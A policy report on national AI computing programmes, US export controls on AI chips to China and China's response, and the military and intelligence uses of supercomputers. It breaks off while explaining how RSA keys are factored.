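The plan also makes the state a first customer for chips designed in Britain. Customers often want chips that others have already tested, while investors want to see customers before they fund a new chip company. Graphcore, a designer of AI chips in Bristol, never found enough buyers and sold itself to the Japanese company SoftBank in 2024. A government promise to buy chips that meet an agreed standard could help such companies at little risk to the state, which pays nothing if the chips fall short. The amounts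 are small, however. Ministers first made such a promise in November 2025, offering up to £100 million, which would buy a few thousand accelerators at Nvidia's prices. That could pay for a first production run but would not keep a chip company in business for long.

Britain is also spending £500 million through a Sovereign AI Unit that backs domestic companies, and a group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. They found no British official documents claiming that the country is trying to match the leaders.

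### Japan, India, South Korea, the Gulf and Russia

Japan's government pays for a public supercomputer, Fugaku, and subsidises private AI clouds. RIKEN is designing Fugaku's successor with Fujitsu and Nvidia, for use from about 2030. The economy ministry helps Japanese companies buy accelerators and rent them out. In April 2024 it offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen (about $470 million) in total. The goal is to have a domestic alternative if foreign services fail or become too expensive, while the country keeps buying from global suppliers.

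India mostly rents its AI computing power from private companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, companies offer their GPUs through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the pool had more than 38,000 GPUs. The government mainly wants Indians to be able to use AI in their own languages, and it supports developers such as Sarvam, whose models are used in health and education.

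South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers and runs a competition between companies that train models from scratch. SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. CNAS reports that it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 73 days, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. By a common rule of thumb, six times the weights in use times the number of tokens, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training Grok 4 took roughly 250 times as many.

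The Gulf states use their money and energy to attract American technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and plans a five-gigawatt campus with American partners. In exchange, it accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN is taking a similar approach and aims for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres, nearly twice what Colossus 2 can draw. Both countries want to be major suppliers as well as users of computing, though much of this capacity is still planned.

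Russia's position is the weakest of the five, because sanctions stop its companies from buying advanced chips openly. Its best-known AI computers belong to the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. Under the 2024 revision of its national AI strategy, Russia aims to raise its supercomputing power for AI from 0.073 exaflop/s in 2022 to at least one exaflop/s by 2030. About 1,000 H100s would be enough to reach one exaflop/s if the target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and even if it refers to 64-bit arithmetic, the total would only equal JUPITER's.

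### Which parts of a system a state controls

A data centre on national territory can still depend on foreigners. Its location determines which local laws apply and whether police can enter. The owner can sell the computers or decide what they are used for. The operator can cut off users or hand over their data, and may have to do so if its home government orders it. The chip supplier has little power over chips it has already delivered but can withhold replacements. The developer of a model can withdraw it if customers use it over the internet, but not if they have a copy of the weights.

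| System | Site | Owner | Operator | Main chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | EuroHPC | Jülich research centre | Nvidia (US) | Users' choice |
| Isambard-AI | Britain | British public sector | University of Bristol | Nvidia (US) | Users' choice, including a planned national model |
| Abu Dhabi sovereign cloud | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Oracle (US) | Nvidia (US) | Customers' choice |
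| A.X K1 | South Korea | SK Telecom | SK Telecom | Nvidia (US) | Korean, with published weights |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | EU | Private consortia | EU-controlled lead partner | Open to suppliers from Europe and friendly countries | Customers' choice |

Who operates a data centre matters because governments claim authority over their own companies even when they work abroad. American and Chinese laws can oblige a company to hand over data wherever it stores them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this could apply. They used an AI search tool to ask about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. For each project they recorded who ran it or provided cloud services there. They also weighted the projects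 by reported investment, because few owners publish how much computing power they have.

American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects described as having AI uses, American companies operated 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value, and host-country companies, excluding Chinese firms, operated 11 percent.

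Richardson and colleagues call their results an initial estimate, with good reason. They found no operator for 53 percent of the projects, which represent 36 percent of the value, so the true American share of their sample could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. The search may also have favoured American firms, because the standard question mentioned partnerships with large companies. The list of presumed operators includes Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who own their servers, and so has less control over those servers than a cloud company has over its own. The data end in 2024, before most of the projects described above. The finding that foreign operators are concentrated in the largest projects seems safe, but the 48 percent figure should not be applied to today's data centres.

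CNAS counts government-backed projects and looks at all their partners. Its index, updated in August 2026, covers 185 projects, of which 59 percent involve infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

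These investment totals are weaker evidence than the project counts. CNAS warns that they mix announced plans with money already spent. Its entry for Abu Dhabi's cloud also looks too high, because $3.54 billion for a little over 4,000 chips is more than $800,000 per chip. That sum, 13 billion dirhams, is the emirate's budget for its whole 2025 to 2027 digital strategy, so the cloud probably accounts for only part of it.

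Dependence on foreign companies may be falling a little. Between April and August, the share of projects that disclose no foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent, although some governments may just have said less about their suppliers. Twenty-one projects now train models from scratch below the frontier, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Of the 25 projects that name the existing model they adapted, 14 used one from the American company Meta.

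### Running models at home and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most states can control inference and deployment but cannot train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A state that paid for one model would soon have to spend several times as much on the next. It would also need researchers with experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

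Inference is much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars would buy a domestic system that runs open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services. Adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more, and testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year.

They advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and own enough chips to run them, because a foreign website that distributes a model can close as easily as a paid service. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the large open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. Abu Dhabi's cloud could therefore run about 60 copies, while a ministry with a single server could not run one properly.

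The argument is convincing for small countries. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that their cost figures are uncertain and rely on recent sources outside academic journals, but even if the figures were wrong by a factor of three, a frontier programme would be out of reach for most governments. The argument is less convincing for the EU as a whole. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 15 days, and one as large as Grok 4's in about 73 days. Europe could therefore have enough computing power for a very large run, at least by today's standards, but the public share of one site would not be enough for both the run and the many experiments that come before it.

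The best argument for greater ambition is Woodward and Rogoyski's own comparison with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, at great expense, because it did not want to rely on an ally's assurances. The same reasoning applies to AI after American export controls led to the worldwide withdrawal of two leading models in June 2026. Open-weight models are only a partial answer, since their developers, nearly all American or Chinese, could stop publishing them.

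The comparison has an important weakness, because delay matters more for AI. Galileo began providing services only in 2016, but the delay did little harm because satellite navigation still did much the same job as in 2000. A frontier model that arrived even three years late would be far behind its rivals.

A state worried about losing access to foreign models doesn't need the best model. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a European project that stayed two years behind the leaders would need about an eighth of the computing they had used for each model. A hospital whose foreign model had stopped working would be much better off with a substitute two years behind than with none. The project would still have to recruit people who know how to train large models, and many of them work for the companies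 Europe wants to depend on less.

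## How governments obtain chips and deny them to rivals

Programmes in Europe, Japan and the Gulf mostly use American-designed accelerators, and their governments can usually buy what they can afford. China has more money than most of them but cannot legally buy the best chips. The US government began restricting what China's computing programmes can buy in 2015, starting with a few named supercomputing centres. It later extended the restrictions to the whole country and, in November 2026, to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

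### The supply chain

Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's accelerators but own no factories to make them, so TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors. Another supplier provides high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and a packaging plant joins the two. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) points out that the finished server also needs power chips and other simple parts from older production lines. China makes many of these parts, so American controls concentrate on the stages that only a few companies can carry out.

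| Stage | Leading suppliers | Main controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Licences for fast accelerators since October 2022 |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | Huawei cut off in 2020; checks on other customers since January 2025 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Licences for HBM since December 2024 |
| Equipment | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (US) | No sales of the most advanced lithography machines; wider limits since October 2022 |
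| Rented use | Cloud and data-centre companies | Licences for large-scale renting since November 2026 |

American officials can block some sales outside the United States under the "foreign direct product" rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how they extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024. They also set a limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), covered every HBM stack then in production.

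Equipment controls take longest to have an effect and are the hardest to get around. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Chinese factories have to use an older type of machine and expose the same layer several times, so more chips come out faulty and each working one costs more.

China can block supplies too. In December 2024, a day after the new American controls, it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also lists magnets and batteries among the goods China could withhold. Losing these would hurt American makers of robots and vehicles more directly than American data centres.

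### From named buyers to a whole country

The first target was the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to ship processors for its upgrade. In February 2015 the department cited nuclear weapons research when it added the machine's designer and three supercomputing centres to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The upgraded Tianhe-2 used a Chinese accelerator instead of Intel's and appeared on the TOP500 in June 2018 at 61 petaflop/s, up from 34. The refusal delayed the upgrade by about three years, and China gained an accelerator it had not planned to build.

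In June 2019 the US Commerce Department added Sugon, a large supercomputer maker, and Higon, which built processors under licence from AMD, to its Entity List. In April 2021 it added four more supercomputing centres and three chip designers. One of the designers, Phytium, relied on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC stopped accepting its orders after the listing.

An entity list covers only buyers that officials have identified, so an unlisted trading company can place the same order. Most of China's AI developers were also private firms with no obvious link to the military. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), therefore restricted the goods themselves. Exporters needed a licence to send China any accelerator above a set speed, equipment for advanced chip factories, or parts for a supercomputer that delivered 100 petaflop/s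 or more at 64-bit precision within a limited space.

The first US speed limit on chip exports to China applied only to chips that were fast and also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for link speed in October 2023.

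### How the threshold works

Since then the main measure has been total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The calculation ignores the sparsity shortcut, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For the H100, and for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule:

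H100 at 16 bits: 989 × 16 = 15,824
H100 at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20 at 16 bits: 148 × 16 = 2,368
H20 at 8 bits: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The US requires a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations, is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that threshold, and the H20's is about half of it. A chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision gets the same score, so a seller can't lower the score by choosing which format to report.

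BIS also feared that buyers would combine many small chips, so it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Lighter controls begin at a TPP of 2,400 for most large chips, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20's area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It is just under both limits, almost certainly by design.

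TPP does not account for memory. During inference a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and link speeds. A January 2026 rule set limits on both TPP and memory speed, and the table shows how they apply to five chips.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Under the 2026 limits (21,000 and 6,500)? |
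|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The old limit of 4,800 still determines which chips need a licence. Officials judge applications case by case for chips below the new limits, and start from a presumption of refusal for chips above them.

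### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration tried to control accelerators worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* required licences for them and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It divided countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Britain, Japan and Germany could buy freely under certain conditions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced national limits equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years, though approved data-centre companies could exceed them.

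For some purchases, buyers in allied countries had to provide a certificate promising not to pass the chips on or rent them out beyond the allied group, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. BIS had to receive the certificate before shipment if the order exceeded a TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

The framework was meant to stop China from using third countries to obtain chips it could not buy directly. It also implied that the United States did not fully trust dozens of friendly governments. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, officials objected to the damage from downgrading those governments "to second-tier status".

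The May announcement was only a press release and left the rule in place. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that exporters had to judge for themselves which parts to follow. Some apparently concluded that they could supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that such sales still needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates that requirement to November 2023. BIS did not formally repeal the framework until 19 November 2026.

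### The rules in force on sales to China

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened the Chinese market to the H200 and similar chips on several conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, which excludes new chips designed only for China, as the H20 was. Exports must not delay American orders, and China may receive at most half as many units as American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, chips bound for China must first pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

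The US government approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Chinese government then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already cleared American controls. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why.

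The November rule restricts the renting of advanced chips. Until then a Chinese company could often use Nvidia's best chips by paying for time in a foreign data centre, because the chips never entered China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later begins to provide such computing also needs a licence, and existing providers must obtain one by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million,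 at one site or across linked sites.

That is a low limit for anyone training a large model:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than five years for a training run of 10^26 operations. They could still be used to adapt an open-weight model or run one that answers customers' questions. A Chinese company could also rent small clusters at several unlinked sites, which would work for inference but not for training one large model.

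The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. ByteDance runs such systems on a huge scale, and a company renting out chips may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using them to rank videos or train a language model. Exporters also need a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will send them on to China. American-owned data centres in those countries can avoid the licence requirement by reporting their shipments.

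Congress may soon tighten these rules. The text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December 2026, would impose new chip-tracking requirements on companies and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Blackwell chips already face a presumption of refusal, but an administration can change that by regulation, as it did for the H200. The bill would also press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. When lawmakers first attached the plan to the bill in July, the Chinese government called it a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

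### How China replaces what it cannot buy

China has responded mainly by making its own accelerators. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that domestic designs had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei had about half of that share. Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned to make 500,000 accelerators. Huawei has also moved its design closer to Nvidia's CUDA software, which should make switching from Nvidia easier.

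Each Ascend chip is slower than a current Nvidia one, so Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips and reaches about 300 petaflop/s at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. However, it draws nearly four times as much power. LineShine also reached first place on the TOP500 by using many domestic chips, though these were ordinary processors rather than accelerators.

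State demand helps these companies. Under the draft data-centre plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026, at least 80 percent of the technology would have to be Chinese. Bloomberg did not report how officials would calculate that share. If they measure it by value, nearly all the accelerators would have to be domestic, because accelerators make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. If they count components, a centre could meet the quota with Chinese racks, cables and cooling units and still use Nvidia chips. The restrictions on H200 imports suggest that officials want the stricter measure, by value.

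The US government has also tried to limit demand for Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips risks breaking American export law, which can be punished with imprisonment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The threat matters little to a company that does business only in China, but it does matter to a bank in Malaysia or the Gulf that also needs American suppliers.

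Chinese buyers also obtain American chips through smugglers, who typically use front companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be roughly a million chips if all were H100s, which each draw about 1.4 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. The two estimates cover different periods, and neither organisation can observe smuggling directly, but both imply that it is large-scale.

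Smuggling and renting can involve the same companies. US officials accuse Megaspeed, a data-centre company, of links to Chinese intelligence, which the Chinese government denies. Megaspeed reportedly bought $12 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some may have gone to China. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, which suggests that much of the foreign capacity had Chinese customers.

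### Whether the controls slow China

Chinese developers say the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Rhodium Group finds that China's leading developers have repeatedly named computing as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. They have some reason to exaggerate, since a chip shortage gives them an excuse for weaker models and an argument for subsidies. But their spending supports the claim, because companies would not pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could get enough good ones at home.

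Even without any controls, Chinese companies would still have bought fewer chips than American ones because they spend less. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Huawei's production plans show how far China is from replacing Nvidia. The company plans to make 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, each rated at about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, half the speed of an H100. Together they would equal about 380,000 H100s, a quarter of the current capacity of Colossus 2, a single American site. Huawei and Cambricon's combined output for the full year would still provide less computing capacity than that site.

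Forecasts of output are much less reliable. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories aim to raise production of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. A wafer has room for about 80 large AI chips, so 20,000 wafers could produce at most 1.6 million. Even if they left no wafers for phones, Huawei and Cambricon would need nearly four-fifths of those chips to work to meet their 2026 plans. Chinese factories are unlikely to manage that with the older lithography machines. The 20,000 may be a monthly figure, in which case China's capacity is twelve times as large and something else must be causing the shortage, perhaps low yields or a lack of memory.

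China can afford to use inefficient chips as long as it can make enough of them, because the extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. Huawei's Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts of power capacity per H100-equivalent, against 0.8 at Colossus 2. At Inner Mongolia's price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100-equivalent at full power for a year costs about $920 at Horinger and would cost about $350 with the more efficient American hardware. The $570 difference is small beside the price of an accelerator, which is tens of thousands of dollars.

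The controls have had a smaller effect on China's finished models than on its computing power. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. He attributes their progress to more efficient designs, smuggled chips, foreign computing and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A lead of several months after four years of controls is a modest result if the aim was to keep China from building advanced AI. It could still matter a great deal if models keep improving as quickly as they have in 2026. The chip shortage also limits how many people and companies can use a Chinese model at once, which rankings of model quality do not measure.

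### Whether they speed up self-reliance

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that the export controls were creating his strongest competitors. Huang had a commercial interest in opposing the controls, but Chan, who supports selective controls, largely agrees with him. Chan argues that the restrictions on Huawei and the rules of 2022 and 2023 turned an old Chinese ambition into an urgent national effort, and that controls may slow China's AI in the near term but speed up the development of its chip industry later.

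China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the US export controls. It founded SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, which were slower and used unfamiliar software, so Huawei had few large users to find faults in them. Huawei's higher market share does not prove that its chips have caught up, since any supplier gains share when the US or Chinese government keeps out its main competitor.

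Some of the apparent self-reliance also depended on TSMC. In 2024 analysts opened a Huawei Ascend accelerator and found a processor that TSMC had made. An intermediary had ordered the parts, and outside estimates put the total at more than two million, enough to supply much of Huawei's production for the following year. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories and packaging plants to check who designed the chips they handle. They must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule leaves designers from China and other restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

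The H200 sales are the best test so far of whether relaxing controls would make China dependent on American chips again. If the controls alone had been driving the switch to domestic chips, Chinese buyers should have returned to Nvidia once they could. Many evidently wanted to, but their government stopped most of the chips in Hong Kong. At the speed of an H100 each, those 600,000 chips would have added about 30 percent to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Chinese officials accepted that loss to protect domestic suppliers, so part of China's shortage in late 2026 was their own choice. The American controls may have led them to adopt this policy, but they kept it after the controls were relaxed.

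This weakens the case for selling chips in order to keep China dependent. It also makes equipment more important than chip sales in the long run, because a protected home market helps Huawei only as far as Chinese factories can make its chips. SMIC is testing a Chinese lithography machine of the older type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects it to need years of further work before factories can use it.

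## Military and intelligence uses of national computers, and their protection

Nuclear weapons designers and code-breakers were among the first customers for fast computers in the 1940s, and they still pay for some of the largest. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, exists mainly to study nuclear weapons.

### From nuclear tests to simulation

The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992, after conducting more than a thousand. Until then, weapons designers had used computer programs to plan each test and had used the results to correct the programs. When a program's predictions did not match the results, they often added an adjustable factor to make them match. This worked as long as they could test again, but a factor fitted to a new weapon may not be accurate for one that has spent thirty years in storage.

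The weapons laboratories now combine records of old nuclear tests, physical models and small experiments. The records show what working weapons did. The models describe how explosives burn, how plutonium flows under pressure and how radiation moves through very hot matter, and the experiments provide data for them. In a tunnel complex in Nevada, scientists squeeze plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. At Los Alamos, X-ray machines photograph mock weapons as they implode, and at Livermore, lasers briefly create temperatures and pressures closer to those of a nuclear explosion. Scientists then compare the complete simulation program with the old tests, ideally without adjusting it separately for each one, and count the remaining errors as uncertainty.

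As a result, designers no longer use some of the old adjustable factors. In one long-standing puzzle, called "energy balance", test data seemed to violate the conservation of energy, and designers corrected for the discrepancy by hand. Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist, worked out the physical cause in the 2000s.

To judge whether a weapon would still work, the laboratories compare its safety margin with their uncertainty:

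confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon's first stage must release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second. If simulations predict 8 units, the margin is 3. With an uncertainty of 1.5, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. If the ratio falls towards 1, the laboratory can try to reduce the uncertainty with new experiments or increase the margin, for instance by replacing the weapon's tritium gas more often, since half of the tritium decays every 12 years.

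Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess each type of weapon and state whether any problem requires a nuclear test. The commander of US Strategic Command gives a separate opinion, and the energy and defence secretaries send the reports to the president. People often call this certification, but the legal term is assessment. The margins are secret, so outsiders can't check them. In October 2025 President Trump called for testing to resume, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions.

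The Energy Department began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in the mid-1990s to provide the computers for this work. Most earlier computer programs had treated a weapon as symmetrical and simulated it in two dimensions, but cracks and corrosion are not symmetrical. Three-dimensional simulation takes a lot of computation. Halving the spacing between grid points gives eight times as many points and requires time steps half as long, so the computer must do 16 times the work.

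ASCI's first large machine, ASCI Red at Sandia, passed one trillion operations per second in 1996. El Capitan is about 1.7 million times faster. If scientists used all that extra speed for finer grids, the grid spacing could shrink by a factor of only about 36, the fourth root of 1.7 million. This is one reason the laboratories keep asking for bigger computers.

El Capitan is at Livermore, runs on a classified network and serves all three weapons laboratories. A smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified research. El Capitan's users study both ageing weapons and new versions, such as the W87-1 warhead, which will have newly made plutonium cores. No nuclear test has checked cores from the new production line, so the laboratories depend on simulation and small experiments to show that any differences in manufacture are harmless.

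Los Alamos will get the next two machines, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open research. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026) said in July that HPE would build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and that it expected full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said they would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". This may be true of some AI tasks but is unlikely for a full weapon simulation. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at about 33 trillion native 64-bit operations per second, roughly half the figure for the AMD chips in El Capitan. Nvidia promises a much higher rate through emulation, so Mission will be an early test of whether emulated arithmetic is good enough for weapons work.

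### What the public record shows about China

The evidence on China is much more limited, and most of it concerns who builds the machines rather than what they are used for. The National University of Defense Technology, which designed the Tianhe computers, belongs to the Chinese military and answers to the Central Military Commission. In 2019 the US Commerce Department stated that a military research institute owned the Wuxi Jiangnan institute, which is linked to the Sunway computers, and that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers.

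American statements are vaguer about the work done on these computers. In 2015 the Commerce Department wrote only that it "believed" nuclear weapons researchers used two Tianhe machines. When the department listed more centres and chip designers in 2021, its secretary, Gina Raimondo, named nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples of what supercomputers help to develop. (Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, which makes them hard to intercept.) The listing did not identify a particular missile or calculation.

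The Washington Post published a more specific account that month, relying partly on former American officials and outside analysts. It reported that the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military institute, was simulating hypersonic flight on a supercomputer with processors from Phytium, one of the chip designers on the list.

Published research can't settle whether China has simulated weapons on its national supercomputers, because the same equations describe airflow around an airliner and a missile. In 2014 researchers from the defence university published a simulation of China's C919 passenger jet on Tianhe-1A. They had the skill and the computer to simulate a weapon too, but that does not prove they did. China's nuclear weapon designers also have a strong motive to use simulation, because China has carried out only about 45 nuclear tests. But they have less test data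 than American designers to check their programs against, so they would probably learn less from a computer as fast as El Capitan.

A military university built leading supercomputers, so the military probably uses them. How much computing time goes to weapons work, and on which machines, is unknown. A hacker claims to have stolen missile schematics from the Tianjin centre, and these could help to answer this if someone authenticates them.

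### Code-breaking

Intelligence agencies rarely explain what their computers do, but some of their spending is visible. Between 2002 and 2010 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the High Productivity Computing Systems programme with partners including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The programme paid IBM, Cray, Sun and others to design machines and programming languages that would shorten the total time users spent writing software and waiting for results. Cray's design led to its XC series, which universities and weather services later bought.

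The programme also included secret work at Oak Ridge. In 2006 the government completed the $41 million Multiprogram Research Facility there, where the NSA designs computers for code-breaking. The facility had 318 scientists and engineers by 2012. That year the journalist James Bamford reported in *Wired* that the NSA had built a very fast machine there, and a former official told him that the agency had made an "enormous" breakthrough against encryption.

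An exascale machine would take far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key, and no plausible secret computer would be fast enough to make such a search practical. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 show that the NSA often got around encryption by stealing keys or weakening products. A mathematical shortcut is also possible. In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues pointed out that many servers agreed on keys using the same few 1024-bit prime numbers. They estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars could break one such prime in a year, and that breaking a single widely used prime would expose connections to two-thirds of the private-network servers they surveyed. They found the leaked documents consistent with such an attack but did not show that the NSA had carried it out.

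### The RSA records of September 2026

Browsers, banks and software makers use RSA to check identities and, in older systems, to exchange keys. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes that an attacker has to find. The fastest known method for an ordinary computer is the number field sieve. It first searches for many numbers that break up into small primes, and thousands of machines can split this work. It then solves a huge sparse system of equations to combine those numbers into two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. The difference between the square roots usually shares a factor with N. Solving the equations is harder to split between machines than the search, because the machines must keep exchanging data.

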